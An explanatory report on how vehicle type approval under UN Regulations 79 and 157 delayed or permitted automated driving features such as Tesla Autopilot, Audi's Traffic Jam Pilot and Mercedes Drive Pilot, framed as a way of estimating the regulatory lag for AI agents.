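# How Vehicle Approval Rules Delay or Release Automated Driving, and What That Means for Forecasting AI Agents

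## How vehicle approval works and what deployment lag means

In most of Europe and many other countries, a car maker may not sell a new model until a public authority has certified that the model meets safety and environmental rules. This procedure is called type approval. The authority examines a type of vehicle, or a type of part such as a steering system, and its certificate covers every identical copy the factory makes. In the United States, the maker itself declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the regulator looks for faults in vehicles already on the road.

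An automated steering function can go on sale in one country years before it becomes lawful in another, and both dates are usually public. The gap between them roughly measures how long approval delays a technology that already works. Forecasters want the same estimate for AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision), because some of the work those agents could do also needs an authority's permission.

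### From a written rule to a certificate

Type approval starts with a fairly detailed rule. Most of the rules for driving functions come from a Geneva treaty, the 1958 Agreement. Its revised text (United Nations, 2016) requires each rule to specify the vehicles or parts it covers, the performance they must reach, the tests that demonstrate that performance, and the date from which authorities may issue approvals.

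The maker then takes its vehicle or system to an approval authority, such as RDW in the Netherlands. The authority can do the testing itself or appoint a technical service, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines as a testing laboratory or a body that carries out assessments and inspections on the authority's behalf. The authority also checks that the factory can keep its output identical to the sample before it issues the approval certificate. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car, and a national office registers the car for the road.

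Most approvals are routine. RDW issues about 50,000 a year for whole vehicles and components. A new driving function can take much longer. RDW examined Tesla's supervised driving system for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads, before approving it.

Approval is harder when no rule covers a function, because the technical service has nothing to test it against. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires makers to show that all new vehicles have type approval, and it accepts approval under the UN rules on its list as EU approval. A maker with a new steering function for the European market is therefore mostly waiting for a UN rule that covers it. There are exemptions for new technology, such as the EU's Article 39 procedure, which lets one member state grant provisional approval, but these also need other governments' votes before the approval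 is valid across borders.

Under self-certification, as the 1958 Agreement defines it, the maker certifies that each product conforms without a prior check by an authority, and officials may take random samples from the market afterwards. A function that no standard mentions can therefore generally go on sale, whereas the missing rule would prevent approval if an authority had to certify the product.

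A product can lose its type approval after it goes on sale. If it breaks the technical requirements, the country that issued the approval must withdraw it unless the maker fixes the fault within three months, a deadline that can be extended once by up to three months. Other countries may ban sales in the meantime.

### The 1958 Agreement and WP.29

The Agreement had 62 parties in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The parties write their rules, the UN Regulations, in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, still known by its old committee number, WP.29. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and meets three times a year. Six working parties of experts prepare its texts. WP.29 created the one for automated driving, GRVA, in 2018 out of the working party on brakes and running gear, according to UNECE's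 *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019).

A draft goes from the working party to WP.29 and then to a vote of the parties, where it needs four-fifths of those present and voting. Governments then have six months from formal notification to object, a wait that engineering progress can't shorten, and the text is rejected if more than a fifth of them do. The amendments that WP.29 adopted in March 2026 had a provisional start date of 2 October, and new Regulations from the same session were due on 20 October (GlobalAutoRegs, *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals*, 2026).

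The press can easily get this interval wrong. When WP.29 adopted the first global rules for driverless systems in June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would take effect in about a month. Francois Guichard, GRVA's secretary, gave the date as January 2027 in an AFP report that CTV News published as *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Only the January date allows for the six months that the 1958 Agreement requires.

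Manufacturers value the Agreement for its mutual recognition. A party that applies a UN Regulation must accept approvals granted under it by any other party, without further tests or paperwork. A British approval is therefore valid in every other country that applies the same Regulation, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval*.

Joining the Agreement does not by itself oblige a country to recognise anything. Cambodia joined in February 2026 and declared that no UN Regulation would bind it until it said otherwise (United Nations, *Cambodia*, 2026). Mongolia joined the same year without such a declaration, and GlobalAutoRegs counts 184 Regulations in force there from 28 June. If a party later decides to apply a Regulation, it notifies the UN Secretary-General, and the Regulation takes effect there 60 days later. The United States has not joined, but it takes part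 through a separate 1998 agreement, under which governments agree global technical regulations by consensus and then put them through their own national rulemaking.

UN Regulations also change, and the kind of change matters for anyone collecting dates. UNECE (2005) circulated a proposal from Japan and the European Commission for drafting guidelines, which separates two main kinds. A supplement clarifies a test or permits something new, and existing approvals stay valid. A series of amendments is a numbered new version that changes what a vehicle must do to win approval, so it comes with a new approval mark and with transitional provisions, a set of dates on which the old version loses its force by steps:

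- the date the new version takes effect, when makers can first apply under it;
- the date after which authorities grant approvals only to vehicles that meet it;
- the date after which countries may refuse to recognise older approvals;
- in some cases, a date on which the older approvals lapse altogether.

If the drafters omit the second and third dates, both default to the first. A new series can therefore allow one function while taking another off the market, and a car that was legal to sell one year may need new approval a few years later.

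### Levels and operating conditions

Engineers classify driving systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise and remains responsible. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human fallback within set limits. DG GROW's *High Level Dialogue on Connected and Automated Driving (CAD)* (2024), a set of slides from the European Commission's industry department, matches Level 2 to UN Regulation 171, Level 3 to UN Regulation 157, and Level 4 to a 2022 EU regulation. EU vehicle law doesn't use the numbered levels. It uses the terms "automated vehicle" where a driver may still have to intervene and "fully automated vehicle" where nobody supervises.

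The limits are the system's operating conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses the engineers' term, operational design domain, and includes weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A level means little without these conditions. A Level 3 system that works only in slow motorway queues is a different product from one that works at full motorway speed, and approval of the first does not cover the second. Measuring a delay therefore requires comparing the same level under the same conditions at the start and end of the period, because otherwise the figure mixes two products.

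### Approval, traffic law and a licence to operate

A driving function may need more than a certificate for the vehicle. Traffic law must also allow people to use it, and a company that wants to carry passengers may need a licence for the service. The number of permissions required depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 car still has a driver in the ordinary legal sense, so it usually needs only vehicle approval. A driverless taxi can need all three permissions.

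The best-known traffic rule at issue is Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. The convention's parties have loosened this rule twice. The first amendment, which the United Nations recorded as accepted in 2016, treats driver assistance systems as compatible with the driver's duties if they meet the international vehicle rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The second, Article 34 bis (text published by the UK government, 2021), deems the driver requirement satisfied while an automated system is driving, provided that the system complies with national technical rules, any applicable international vehicle rules, and national law on its operation.

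That second change was slow even though the parties agreed on it. A separate UN forum on road safety adopted the text in September 2020, and the UN circulated it in January 2021. Governments then had twelve months to object, followed by a required six-month wait before the article took effect on 14 July 2022.

The old wording did not necessarily delay automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) sets out the British government's view that the Convention had always left enough room for them and that the amendment merely clarified this. On that view, Britain had faced no legal obstacle, while a country that read Article 8 strictly faced one until 2022. The date the amendment took effect can therefore mark the end of a legal delay in some markets but not in others.

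Permission to run a service is decided at a lower level of government than vehicle approval. The 2022 EU regulation sets out how an authority approves a driverless system, but it leaves member states free to regulate how such vehicles circulate in traffic and how safely they operate in local transport services. A robotaxi company could therefore hold a valid EU approval and still not be allowed to run a service in any city.

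### Measuring the lag

The interesting quantity for a forecaster is deployment lag, the time from a function's capability date to its lawful availability in a given market. The capability date is the day a maker first offered the function to the public anywhere. Lawful availability means that buyers in that market can get the function and legally use it. Each market has its own lag, so one function can have dozens of lags.

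A single number hides the cause of the delay. Guichard told Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that the new driverless rules break a deadlock, after about a decade in which early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed. That puts a good part of the weight on missing rules. But a company whose cars could not yet drive safely without a human would also have had nothing to sell, with or without a UN Regulation. Four kinds of waiting need separate counts:

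- waiting for a rule, which runs from the capability date until the rules that the function needs are in force, traffic law included;
- review, from the maker's application to the certificate;
- recognition abroad, from the certificate to the day on which the target market accepts it;
- the maker's own commercial delay, which takes in any time the maker lets pass before applying and any time between legal permission and actual sale.

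A hypothetical Level 2 function merges onto motorways by itself. Its manufacturer launches it in the United States, gets it approved in Sweden under an amended UN Regulation, and wants to sell it in a country that belongs to the 1958 Agreement but has not yet applied that Regulation.

| Period | What happens | Months | Part of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2018 to 1 January 2021 | The function is on sale in the US; WP.29 drafts and adopts an amendment, which takes effect | 34 | Waiting for a rule |
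| 1 January to 1 July 2021 | The maker adapts its software and prepares its application | 6 | Commercial delay |
| 1 July 2021 to 1 March 2022 | The Swedish authority and its technical service test the system and issue the certificate | 8 | Review |
| 1 March to 1 September 2022 | The target country notifies the UN on 3 July that it will apply the Regulation, which binds it on the sixtieth day | 6 | Recognition abroad |
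| 1 September to 1 December 2022 | The maker translates the manual, trains dealers and starts sales | 3 | Commercial delay |

The total is 57 months. The authority's examination, which people tend to think of as "approval", accounts for 8 of them. In Sweden the maker could have started selling on 1 March 2022, after 48 months, because sales there did not require recognition abroad.

Real cases are rarely this simple, mostly because the periods overlap. Suppose the maker had spent 2018 to 2020 rebuilding the function for European road markings and would not have been ready to apply before July 2021. The table would still assign 34 months to the missing rule, yet an earlier rule would not have brought the sale forward. The month counts show how long each period lasted, but estimating how much time a faster regulator would have saved also requires judging when the maker would have been ready,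 and makers seldom publish that date.

The start date is the weakest part of the measurement, because the first public release is an imperfect sign that a function works well. Under self-certification, the maker chooses the release date and may release a function that drivers still have to correct often, which makes the start date too early and the lag look too long. A cautious maker may instead hold back a function that has worked in testing for years, which makes the start date too late and the lag look too short.

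The product an authority approves may also differ from the one that first went on sale. RDW warns that European cars run different software from American ones and that the two versions of Tesla's system are not comparable. In the invented case, if the 2018 version often missed its merges and an update on 1 March 2020 fixed the problem, counting from the update would cut the lag from 57 months to 33 and the wait for a rule from 34 months to 10.

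## UN Regulation 79 and Tesla Autopilot in Europe

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, reached Dutch drivers in October 2015, about two weeks after American drivers, even though UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, appeared at the time to forbid automatic steering above parking speed. In 2019, Tesla restricted Autopilot on its older European models to comply with a newer version of the regulation.

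### The speed limit in the older text

In 2015 authorities used Regulation 79 as amended by the 01 series. UN/ECE's *Regulation No 79* (2008), the edition in the EU's Official Journal, divides steering assistance into two functions. An automatically commanded steering function acts continuously to help the driver follow a path, park or manoeuvre at low speed. A corrective steering function acts for a limited time, for example to keep the car in its lane.

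The automatic steering function had to switch itself off, with a warning, once the car went above 12 km/h, which was 20 per cent over the function's 10 km/h limit. Corrective steering had no speed limit.

A system that steers along a motorway for minutes at a time seems to count as automatic steering. The introduction to the old text of Regulation 79 gives lane keeping as an example of automatic steering and puts "lane departure avoidance" under corrective steering. On that reading, no authority could have approved Autopilot's steering under the regulation. To approve it, an authority had to treat continuous steering as a long series of corrections or conclude that the regulation contained no requirement for such a system.

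### How the Netherlands approved Autopilot

In a submission to a Dutch public consultation, Tesla describes RDW as its type-approval authority for the European market. Tesla applied to RDW for approval of Autopilot, which RDW granted in 2015, and EU law made that approval valid in every member state.

Swedish transport officials later told the Dutch broadcaster Zembla that RDW and Tesla had "creatively interpreted" the rules, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tesla's Autopilot "approved in Netherlands through loophole"* (2025). A whistleblower inside RDW had warned other countries that the decision was wrong. RDW confirms the internal disagreement but says the system met the legal requirements.

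The legal dispute is about whether Autopilot broke an existing requirement or was not covered by any. A flow chart in the Dutch Safety Board's *Wie stuurt?* (2019) shows why this mattered under the EU directive then in force. If a system failed a requirement, the maker had to prove its safety under Article 20, the forerunner of today's Article 39 exemption, and the approval was at first valid in only one country. If no requirement existed, the authority did its own assessment and approved the system unless it found signs of danger.

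According to the board, regulators disagreed about similar new systems that combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping. The Netherlands approved the combination under the existing requirements, while Germany opened an Article 20 procedure because its authority thought the system didn't fit them. The board doesn't name the car in that passage, but elsewhere it lists Autopilot as an example of the combination.

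The old text supports the Swedish officials, since it describes lane keeping as automatic steering. But Tesla wasn't getting special treatment, because authorities had also allowed simpler lane-keeping systems, on sale since 2014, without any specific requirements.

Approval on this basis was weak evidence of safety. According to the board, assessors often reasoned that because nobody could demonstrate an effect on road safety, nobody could call the effect negative, so the system met the condition of being at least as safe. In 2019 the board still listed Autopilot's effect on safety as unknown.

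The lack of a rule did not stop a new driving function in 2015, but it has been a much bigger obstacle since 2018, when the European Commission decided that new assistance systems without detailed requirements must go through Article 20.

The lag was about two weeks. Tesla began sending the software to American owners in mid-October 2015, and NL Times' *Tesla "irresponsible" on self-driving cars says traffic assoc* (2015) reported on 26 October that some 2,000 Dutch owners would receive it that week. The Dutch road-safety association Veilig Verkeer Nederland objected, without effect. If RDW had taken the German view, Tesla would have needed an exemption or had to wait until October 2018, when, by the board's dating, the first lane-keeping requirements took effect. The same car under the same written rule could therefore have had a lag of three years if a different regulator had interpreted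 the rule. A forecaster who had only the text of Regulation 79 in 2015 would probably have predicted the longer lag.

Other governments could do little once RDW had decided. The Swedish Transport Agency reportedly considered stopping Tesla sales for six months over software updates to Autopilot. It wrote to RDW, then closed its inquiry without a ban, according to InsideEVs' *Swedish Transport Authority Won't Shut Down Tesla Sales*.

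### The six categories

WP.29 replaced the single speed limit with categories of automatic steering, based on what the system does and how far it can act without a new instruction from the driver. The categories are in *UN Regulation No. 79* (United Nations, 2018), the consolidated text with the 03 series of amendments, which took effect on 18 October 2018.

| Category | What the system does | Position in the 03 series |
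|---|---|---|
| A | Steers at up to 10 km/h, on demand, for parking and slow manoeuvres | Requirements in force |
| B1 | Helps the driver keep the car in its lane | Requirements in force |
| B2 | Keeps the car in its lane for extended periods without further command or confirmation | Out of scope |
| C | Performs a single manoeuvre, such as a lane change, when the driver commands it | Requirements in force |
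| D | Proposes a single manoeuvre and performs it after the driver confirms | Out of scope |
| E | Finds and completes manoeuvres for extended periods without further command | Out of scope |

Regulation 79 defines categories B2, D and E but sets no tests for them. Its scope clause excludes them "until specific provisions are introduced", and the paragraph for B2 is an empty placeholder. An authority therefore had no requirements to certify such a system against. After the Commission's 2018 decision, it couldn't treat the lack of requirements as permission either, so only the exemption procedure remained. Ford later used that procedure for hands-off motorway driving, according to RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*.

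Some of the categories differ only slightly. A category C car and a category D car can make an identical lane change, but in C the driver decides to overtake and signals, while in D the car suggests overtaking and the driver agrees. Only C could get approval. B1 and B2 are even closer. DutchNews.nl describes Autopilot as steering the car on motorways "for extended periods", which is almost the definition of B2. In practice, such a system stays in B1 because it must check that the driver is holding the wheel.

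### Limits on bends and on hands-off driving

The maker of a B1 system declares the maximum sideways acceleration at which the system will keep the vehicle in its lane. Sideways acceleration in a bend equals the speed squared divided by the bend's radius. For cars, the declared maximum may not exceed 3 m/s², roughly a third of the acceleration of gravity, at any speed.

On a level bend with a radius of 250 m, the 3 m/s² limit allows a top speed of √(3 × 250) = 27.4 m/s, or about 99 km/h. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs a radius of at least 435 m. Many motorway bends are gentler than that, so the limit matters most on slip roads, interchanges and country roads.

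The rule also sets a low minimum. Between 100 and 130 km/h, a maker must declare a lateral acceleration of at least 0.8 m/s², which at 130 km/h is enough only for bends with a radius of about 1,630 m or more. Two cars with the same B1 approval can therefore differ widely in how well they follow a curve.

If a bend requires more sideways acceleration than the declared maximum, the system must keep helping to steer but no longer has to hold the lane. If a front tyre starts to cross the marking while the driver is not steering, the car must give a visual warning along with a sound or vibration. The driver must be able to override the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. The system also may not change its sideways acceleration too abruptly.

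The system must also detect whether the driver is holding the wheel. Within 15 seconds of the driver letting go, it must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel. By 30 seconds, the picture must turn red and a warning sound must start. If the driver still does nothing, the system must switch off within another 30 seconds and give an emergency sound different from the first. The rule allows a driver to go up to a minute without touching the wheel.

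### Lane changes and the traffic behind

Category C covers lane changes that the driver orders with the indicator. The system may work only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists, have a physical barrier or strip between the two directions, and have at least two lanes each way. The car must confirm this by at least two independent means, so a map alone is not enough.

The car may start moving sideways one second after the driver signals, and it must reach the lane marking between three and five seconds after the signal. It then has less than five seconds to finish crossing. The system must cancel the lane change if it detects that the driver isn't holding the wheel when the crossing should begin.

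It must also cancel if the gap behind is too short. Regulation 79 calls a lane change critical if a vehicle approaching in the target lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second behind. The shortest safe distance at the start is:

S = (v_rear − v) × 0.4 + (v_rear − v)² ÷ (2 × 3) + v × 1

Here v is the speed of the car changing lanes and v_rear is the speed of the approaching vehicle, both in metres per second. The first term is the distance lost in the 0.4 seconds before the approaching driver brakes. The squared term is the distance lost while that driver brakes at 3 m/s², and the last is the one-second gap that must remain.

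The system can only react to vehicles its sensors pick up. Makers must declare how far back the sensors can detect an approaching vehicle. This range must be at least 55 m and is tested with a motorcycle. The formula assumes that a vehicle just beyond that range is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s. Setting S to 55 and solving for v gives 23.5 m/s, about 85 km/h. The approaching vehicle is then 12.6 m/s faster and gains 5.0 m before its driver brakes and 26.5 m during braking. The one-second gap takes up the remaining 23.5 m.

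A car with 55 m sensors may thus not normally change lanes by itself below 85 km/h, which rules out a lot of ordinary driving in roadworks and moderate congestion. To go down to 60 km/h its sensors would need to reach about 87 m. There are two ways around the minimum speed:

- In a country with a general limit below 130 km/h, a car that can tell which country it is in may use the local limit. With a limit of 110 km/h, 55 m sensors are enough from about 59 km/h.
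- The car may change lanes at lower speeds if it has already detected another vehicle behind it in the target lane, within sensor range, and the formula shows that the gap is safe.

### The 2019 restriction on Model S and Model X

Tesla's software version 19.16 cut Autopilot back in 30 markets, from Iceland to Turkey. A hacker known as GreenTheOnly published the release notes, and The Drive's *Tesla Limits Autopilot In Europe Due To New UN/ECE Regulations* matched them to paragraphs of Regulation 79. The update, which went to Model S and Model X, changed three functions:

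- Autosteer, the lane-steering function, could no longer turn the wheel as far, which made sharp bends harder for it.
- An automatic lane change had to begin within five seconds of the driver signalling.
- Summon, which moves the car while the driver stands outside, now needed a phone connected to the car by Bluetooth. The Drive suggests that the rule's 6 m limit on remote parking may explain this, but also gives another possible reason.

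The Regulation allows five seconds to start a lane change. Tesla's own wording, quoted in Engadget's *Tesla adjusts Autopilot to comply with new EU regulations*, agrees, but The Drive describes the five seconds as the time allowed to complete one. Engadget also reports that the Model 3 needed no change because it already complied. But the newer rule had delayed Autopilot for the first European Model 3 buyers, whose cars arrived without it while Tesla waited for approval.

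The Drive traces the cut to a transitional clause that let countries refuse approvals first issued after 1 April 2018 under an older version of Regulation 79. The regulation contains several such clauses, which treat old and new approvals differently.

| Approval under | First issued | Other countries must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 01 series | Before 1 April 2018 | Until 1 April 2021 |
| 01 series | After 1 April 2018 | No longer |
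| 02 series | Before 1 September 2019 | Until 1 September 2021 |
| 02 series | After 1 September 2019 | No longer |

Approvals that the new requirements don't affect stay valid beyond these dates. Autopilot's steering plainly was affected.

The clause that The Drive quotes does not by itself explain the timing, because an approval from 2015 would have stood until April 2021, about two years after Tesla acted. Tesla may have changed the Model S and Model X enough to need a new approval, which would have come under the newer rule. It may also have preferred one version of the software for all its European cars, but both explanations are guesses. The law did not generally require changes to cars already on the road, since, according to the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, admitted vehicles need no modification when the approval requirements change. Owners still lost functions that had been lawful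 when they bought the car, because Tesla could change them over the air.

Autopilot became lawful in the Netherlands in 2015, but the version sold there after 2019 steered less sharply than the 2015 version. A table that gives a single deployment date for "Autopilot in Europe" would hide this reduction.

### The attempt to relax the B1 limits

Carmakers soon asked GRVA, the working party on automated driving, for changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019) lists a July 2019 paper on the sideways-acceleration values for B1 systems. The paper included a proposal to let a car change speed during the test to stay within the limit in a curve. AVERE, an association for electric vehicles, followed in February 2020 with two proposals to amend the rules on automatic steering.

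The European Commission, South Korea, Britain and OICA, the international association of car makers, supported the proposals. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had concerns. Sweden and France commented, Russia offered alternative wording, and Britain drafted text to address Sweden's comments. GRVA was still divided after a week of revised drafts. It agreed to look at another version at its next session if time allowed, and the chair suggested a general review of the Regulation in September 2020.

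GRVA adopted a third AVERE proposal despite a Dutch objection that it did not improve safety, and sent it to WP.29 for a vote in June 2020 as a supplement to the 03 series.

An AVERE member had reported problems with how its cars behaved, and the Dutch expert bluntly attributed them to the manufacturer's own design choices, not to the Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs does not name the manufacturer. The Netherlands, which had approved Autopilot in 2015 under a generous reading of the Regulation, was now among the countries resisting a looser rule. RDW was closely involved in both the approval and the resistance, since the Dutch ministry has an RDW official represent the country in WP.29.

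### Complaints and reasons

The makers' complaints about bends are partly justified. If a system reaches the ceiling halfway round a curve, the driver has to supply the rest of the steering, perhaps at short notice, so the ceiling can cause the surprise it is meant to prevent. Regulators can reply that a well-designed car would slow down before the bend. The July 2019 proposal made most sense on this point, because a car gets no credit for slowing down in a test at constant speed.

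The stated purpose of Regulation 79's steering limits is to keep the driver able to steer and to avoid unexpected behaviour by the vehicle. The same requirement caps the force needed to override the system at 50 newtons. If the system could steer harder, a driver correcting a mistake would have less time before the car left its lane.

The lane-change rules have a clearer justification. The person at risk is often someone outside the car, such as a motorcyclist coming up at 130 km/h, and the car's owner can't accept that risk on the motorcyclist's behalf. Tesla's customers can no longer signal and let the car wait for a gap, and the minimum speed excludes many situations in which a human driver would change lanes without trouble. But the formula isn't especially strict. It assumes that the approaching rider notices and starts braking within 0.4 seconds of the car crossing the line, which is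 quick for a human, though the indicator will have been flashing for at least three seconds by then.

Driver attention is harder to settle. The Dutch Safety Board argued in *Who is in control?* (2020) that automation takes over the easy parts of driving, leaves people the hard ones, and makes them less alert just when they need to react within seconds. The Netherlands presented the report to GRVA in February 2020, at the session that debated AVERE's proposals. RDW disagreed with some of the board's conclusions. It held that regulators did not need to validate the software of Level 2 systems, because the driver formally remains in charge. The board answered that drivers do not experience or use the systems that way.

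DutchNews.nl links Autopilot to hundreds of accidents worldwide, including more than 40 fatal crashes that American authorities investigated. Without data on the distance driven and on comparable drivers without Autopilot, these counts cannot show whether the system raised or lowered the risk. They also include cars outside Europe, where the limits of Regulation 79 did not apply.

### What later amendments changed

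The next substantial revisions took effect on 7 January 2022, two and a half years after the July 2019 paper. GlobalAutoRegs lists a supplement to the 03 series that aligned the lane-centring provisions with UN Regulation 157, the rule for Level 3 systems. The supplement also added a tolerance to the test for a critical lane change and let the lane-change function stay on standby while the car briefly passes through an unsuitable stretch of road.

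A new 04 series started on the same day. It introduced a risk mitigation function, an automatic emergency response for a driver who has become incapacitated or stopped responding while the system is steering. Later supplements made smaller changes:

- In October 2022, an amendment clarified that a B1 system may be unable to keep assisting after it passes its limits, depending on the maker's safety concept.
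- In January 2024, drivers no longer had to switch the lane-change function on again after entering a suitable road, if they had already activated it together with lane keeping.
- In January 2025, drivers could stand further than 6 m from the car during remote parking with a trailer, so that they could supervise from behind.

None of the supplements that GlobalAutoRegs describes raises the 3 m/s² ceiling, though it does not describe every supplement. The January 2024 amendment shows how long even an uncontroversial fix can take, as it came more than five years after the 03 series took effect. According to the proposal, the second activation confused drivers and discouraged most of them from using the function.

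Supplements in September 2024 and September 2025 adjusted the boundary between Regulation 79 and the new UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance more broadly. By then, WP.29 had moved much of the work it had postponed under Regulation 79 into Regulation 171.

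## Level 3 driving: the Audi A8, UN Regulation 157 and Mercedes Drive Pilot

Audi announced a Level 3 system for its A8 saloon in July 2017 but never sold it. Honda leased a small series of Level 3 cars to customers in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes-Benz opened orders for Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. By early 2026 Mercedes and BMW, the only makers offering Level 3 in Germany, had decided to leave it out of their facelifted flagships.

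### Audi's Traffic Jam Pilot

Audi designed Traffic Jam Pilot to drive the A8 in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The driver could look away from the road while a camera tracked their head movement and blinking to check that they were ready to take over. If traffic cleared, the car would prompt the driver to take over, and if the driver ignored repeated warnings, it would brake to a stop in its lane, according to Volkswagen Group's *Tomorrow autonomous driving, today the Traffic Jam Pilot*. Audi (2017) planned to bring the system into production gradually from 2018.

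The system apparently worked, at least in demonstrations. SlashGear's *Audi Abandons Self-Driving Plans For Current Flagship* describes a 2017 test drive in which the car steered, braked and kept its speed on the motorway, then handed control back at the exit. One press drive is too little evidence to tell how often the system would have failed over millions of kilometres.

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers use Level 3 systems, and was the first country to do so, according to Mercedes-Benz (2021). But no manufacturer could get a car with such a system approved, because Regulation 79 had no tests for it. At the A8's launch, Audi warned that approval procedures and their timescales differed around the world, Just Auto reported. Audi sold the car with the function switched off, hoping to enable it later.

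In May 2020 Audi gave up on the system for that generation of the A8. It gave several reasons to Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020):

- no legal framework for Level 3 existed, so Audi could not get approval for a series-production car anywhere in the world;
- the A8 had already used up much of its model life;
- development was complex and expensive;
- Audi had to weigh its forecast of how many buyers would order the option, and the expected demand in each country.

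The legal reason explains why Audi did not sell the system in 2018 and 2019, but it does not explain well why Audi dropped it when it did. Autovista24 published Audi's statement on 11 May 2020, and WP.29 adopted a rule for this kind of system 44 days later. The carmakers' association took part in GRVA's work, so Audi almost certainly knew that the rule was close. SlashGear expected a facelifted A8 in 2021, by which time the rule would be in force. The deciding factors were probably the short remaining model life and doubtful demand, although the long wait for a rule had used up much of that model life.

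"Anywhere in the world" was also a slight exaggeration. Japan had changed its vehicle law the month before, and Honda soon used it.

### What Regulation 157 requires

WP.29 adopted UN Regulation 157 on 24 June 2020 by 42 votes to none, with one abstention. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it. The regulation covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without the driver's input. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, the same limit Audi had chosen three years earlier.

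The requirements below come from United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which includes the later amendment to 130 km/h.

**Operating conditions.** The system is allowed only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It switches on only if the driver asks for it, is belted into the seat, and appears able to take over. The weather and the road must also be suitable, and the car's self-check and data recorder must be working. Normally, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over if one of these conditions lapses.

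**Watching the driver.** The driver may look away but may not fall asleep or leave the seat. The car must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available to take over, such as blinking and deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

The car keeps driving while it asks the driver to take over. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop immediately. The request must become more insistent within four seconds, with a vibration or similar physical signal if the car is moving. Unless the car or the system has a severe fault, the driver gets at least ten seconds before the car begins stopping by itself.

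For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A car that holds 60 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 167 + 35 = 202 m to stop. At 130 km/h it needs about 361 + 163 = 524 m.

The minimum risk manoeuvre is the automatic stop that follows an unanswered request for the driver to take over. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It stops in its lane, but a car that can change lanes by itself should first move to a place such as the hard shoulder if that reduces the risk. The driver then has to restart the engine before using the system again.

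**Data recording.** A recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, each takeover request and its cause, emergency manoeuvres, automatic stops, serious faults and detected collisions. Each entry needs a timestamp accurate to one second, and investigators must be able to read the data after a crash. In September 2022 GRVA agreed that the recorder was mainly for monitoring the safety of automated driving. It considered liability a possible secondary use.

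**Cut-ins.** The most detailed safety test concerns a slower car that moves into the lane just ahead. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, is greater than:

TTC = v_rel ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car braking at 6 m/s² closes v_rel² ÷ 12 metres of the gap before it matches the other car's speed. At the initial closing speed, it would cover that distance in v_rel ÷ 12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allow for the system to react. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

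Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a car doing 30 km/h cuts in. Their speeds differ by 8.3 m/s, so the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 m. If the gap is 10 m, the system must avoid the crash. If the gap is 5 m, a crash doesn't count as a failure of this test, but the system must not switch itself off and must still try to limit the harm.

The formula applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed after it cuts in. If that car also brakes, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. An annex contains models of an attentive driver that authorities may use as guidance. The standard is demanding, since real drivers in a traffic jam are often looking at their phones, but it still allows collisions that a careful driver would not have avoided.

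### Honda in Japan and Mercedes in Germany

Honda reached customers first because Japan did not wait for the UN rule. Japan amended its vehicle law to bring automated driving systems under the national safety standards from April 2020, according to SIP-adus (2022), the government's research programme on automated driving. The transport ministry approved Honda's Legend saloon that November, about ten weeks before Regulation 157 took effect. Honda leased out 100 of the cars from March 2021. The system worked in motorway congestion at up to about 50 km/h, so it was even more restricted than the A8's would have been.

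Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, the KBA, approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot system under the UN regulation in December 2021, ten and a half months after the regulation took effect. Orders opened five months later, on 17 May 2022, at 5,000 euros before tax for the S-Class, according to Automotive World's *Conditionally automated driving* (2022). The electric EQS needed a further assistance package, which brought the price to 7,430 euros.

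Drivers could use Drive Pilot on 13,191 km of German motorway, in dense traffic and at up to 60 km/h. To support the system, Mercedes added a laser scanner, a rear camera, microphones to pick up sirens and a sensor for wet roads. It also duplicated the steering, braking and electrical systems so that one failure would not leave the car out of control. The company accepted legal responsibility for accidents caused by the system, according to *Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot launched in Germany* (2022).

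German traffic law was not a constraint at this stage. Mercedes opened orders for Drive Pilot two months before the Vienna Convention's new article on automated driving took effect in July 2022, so Germany evidently did not think it had to wait for that change.

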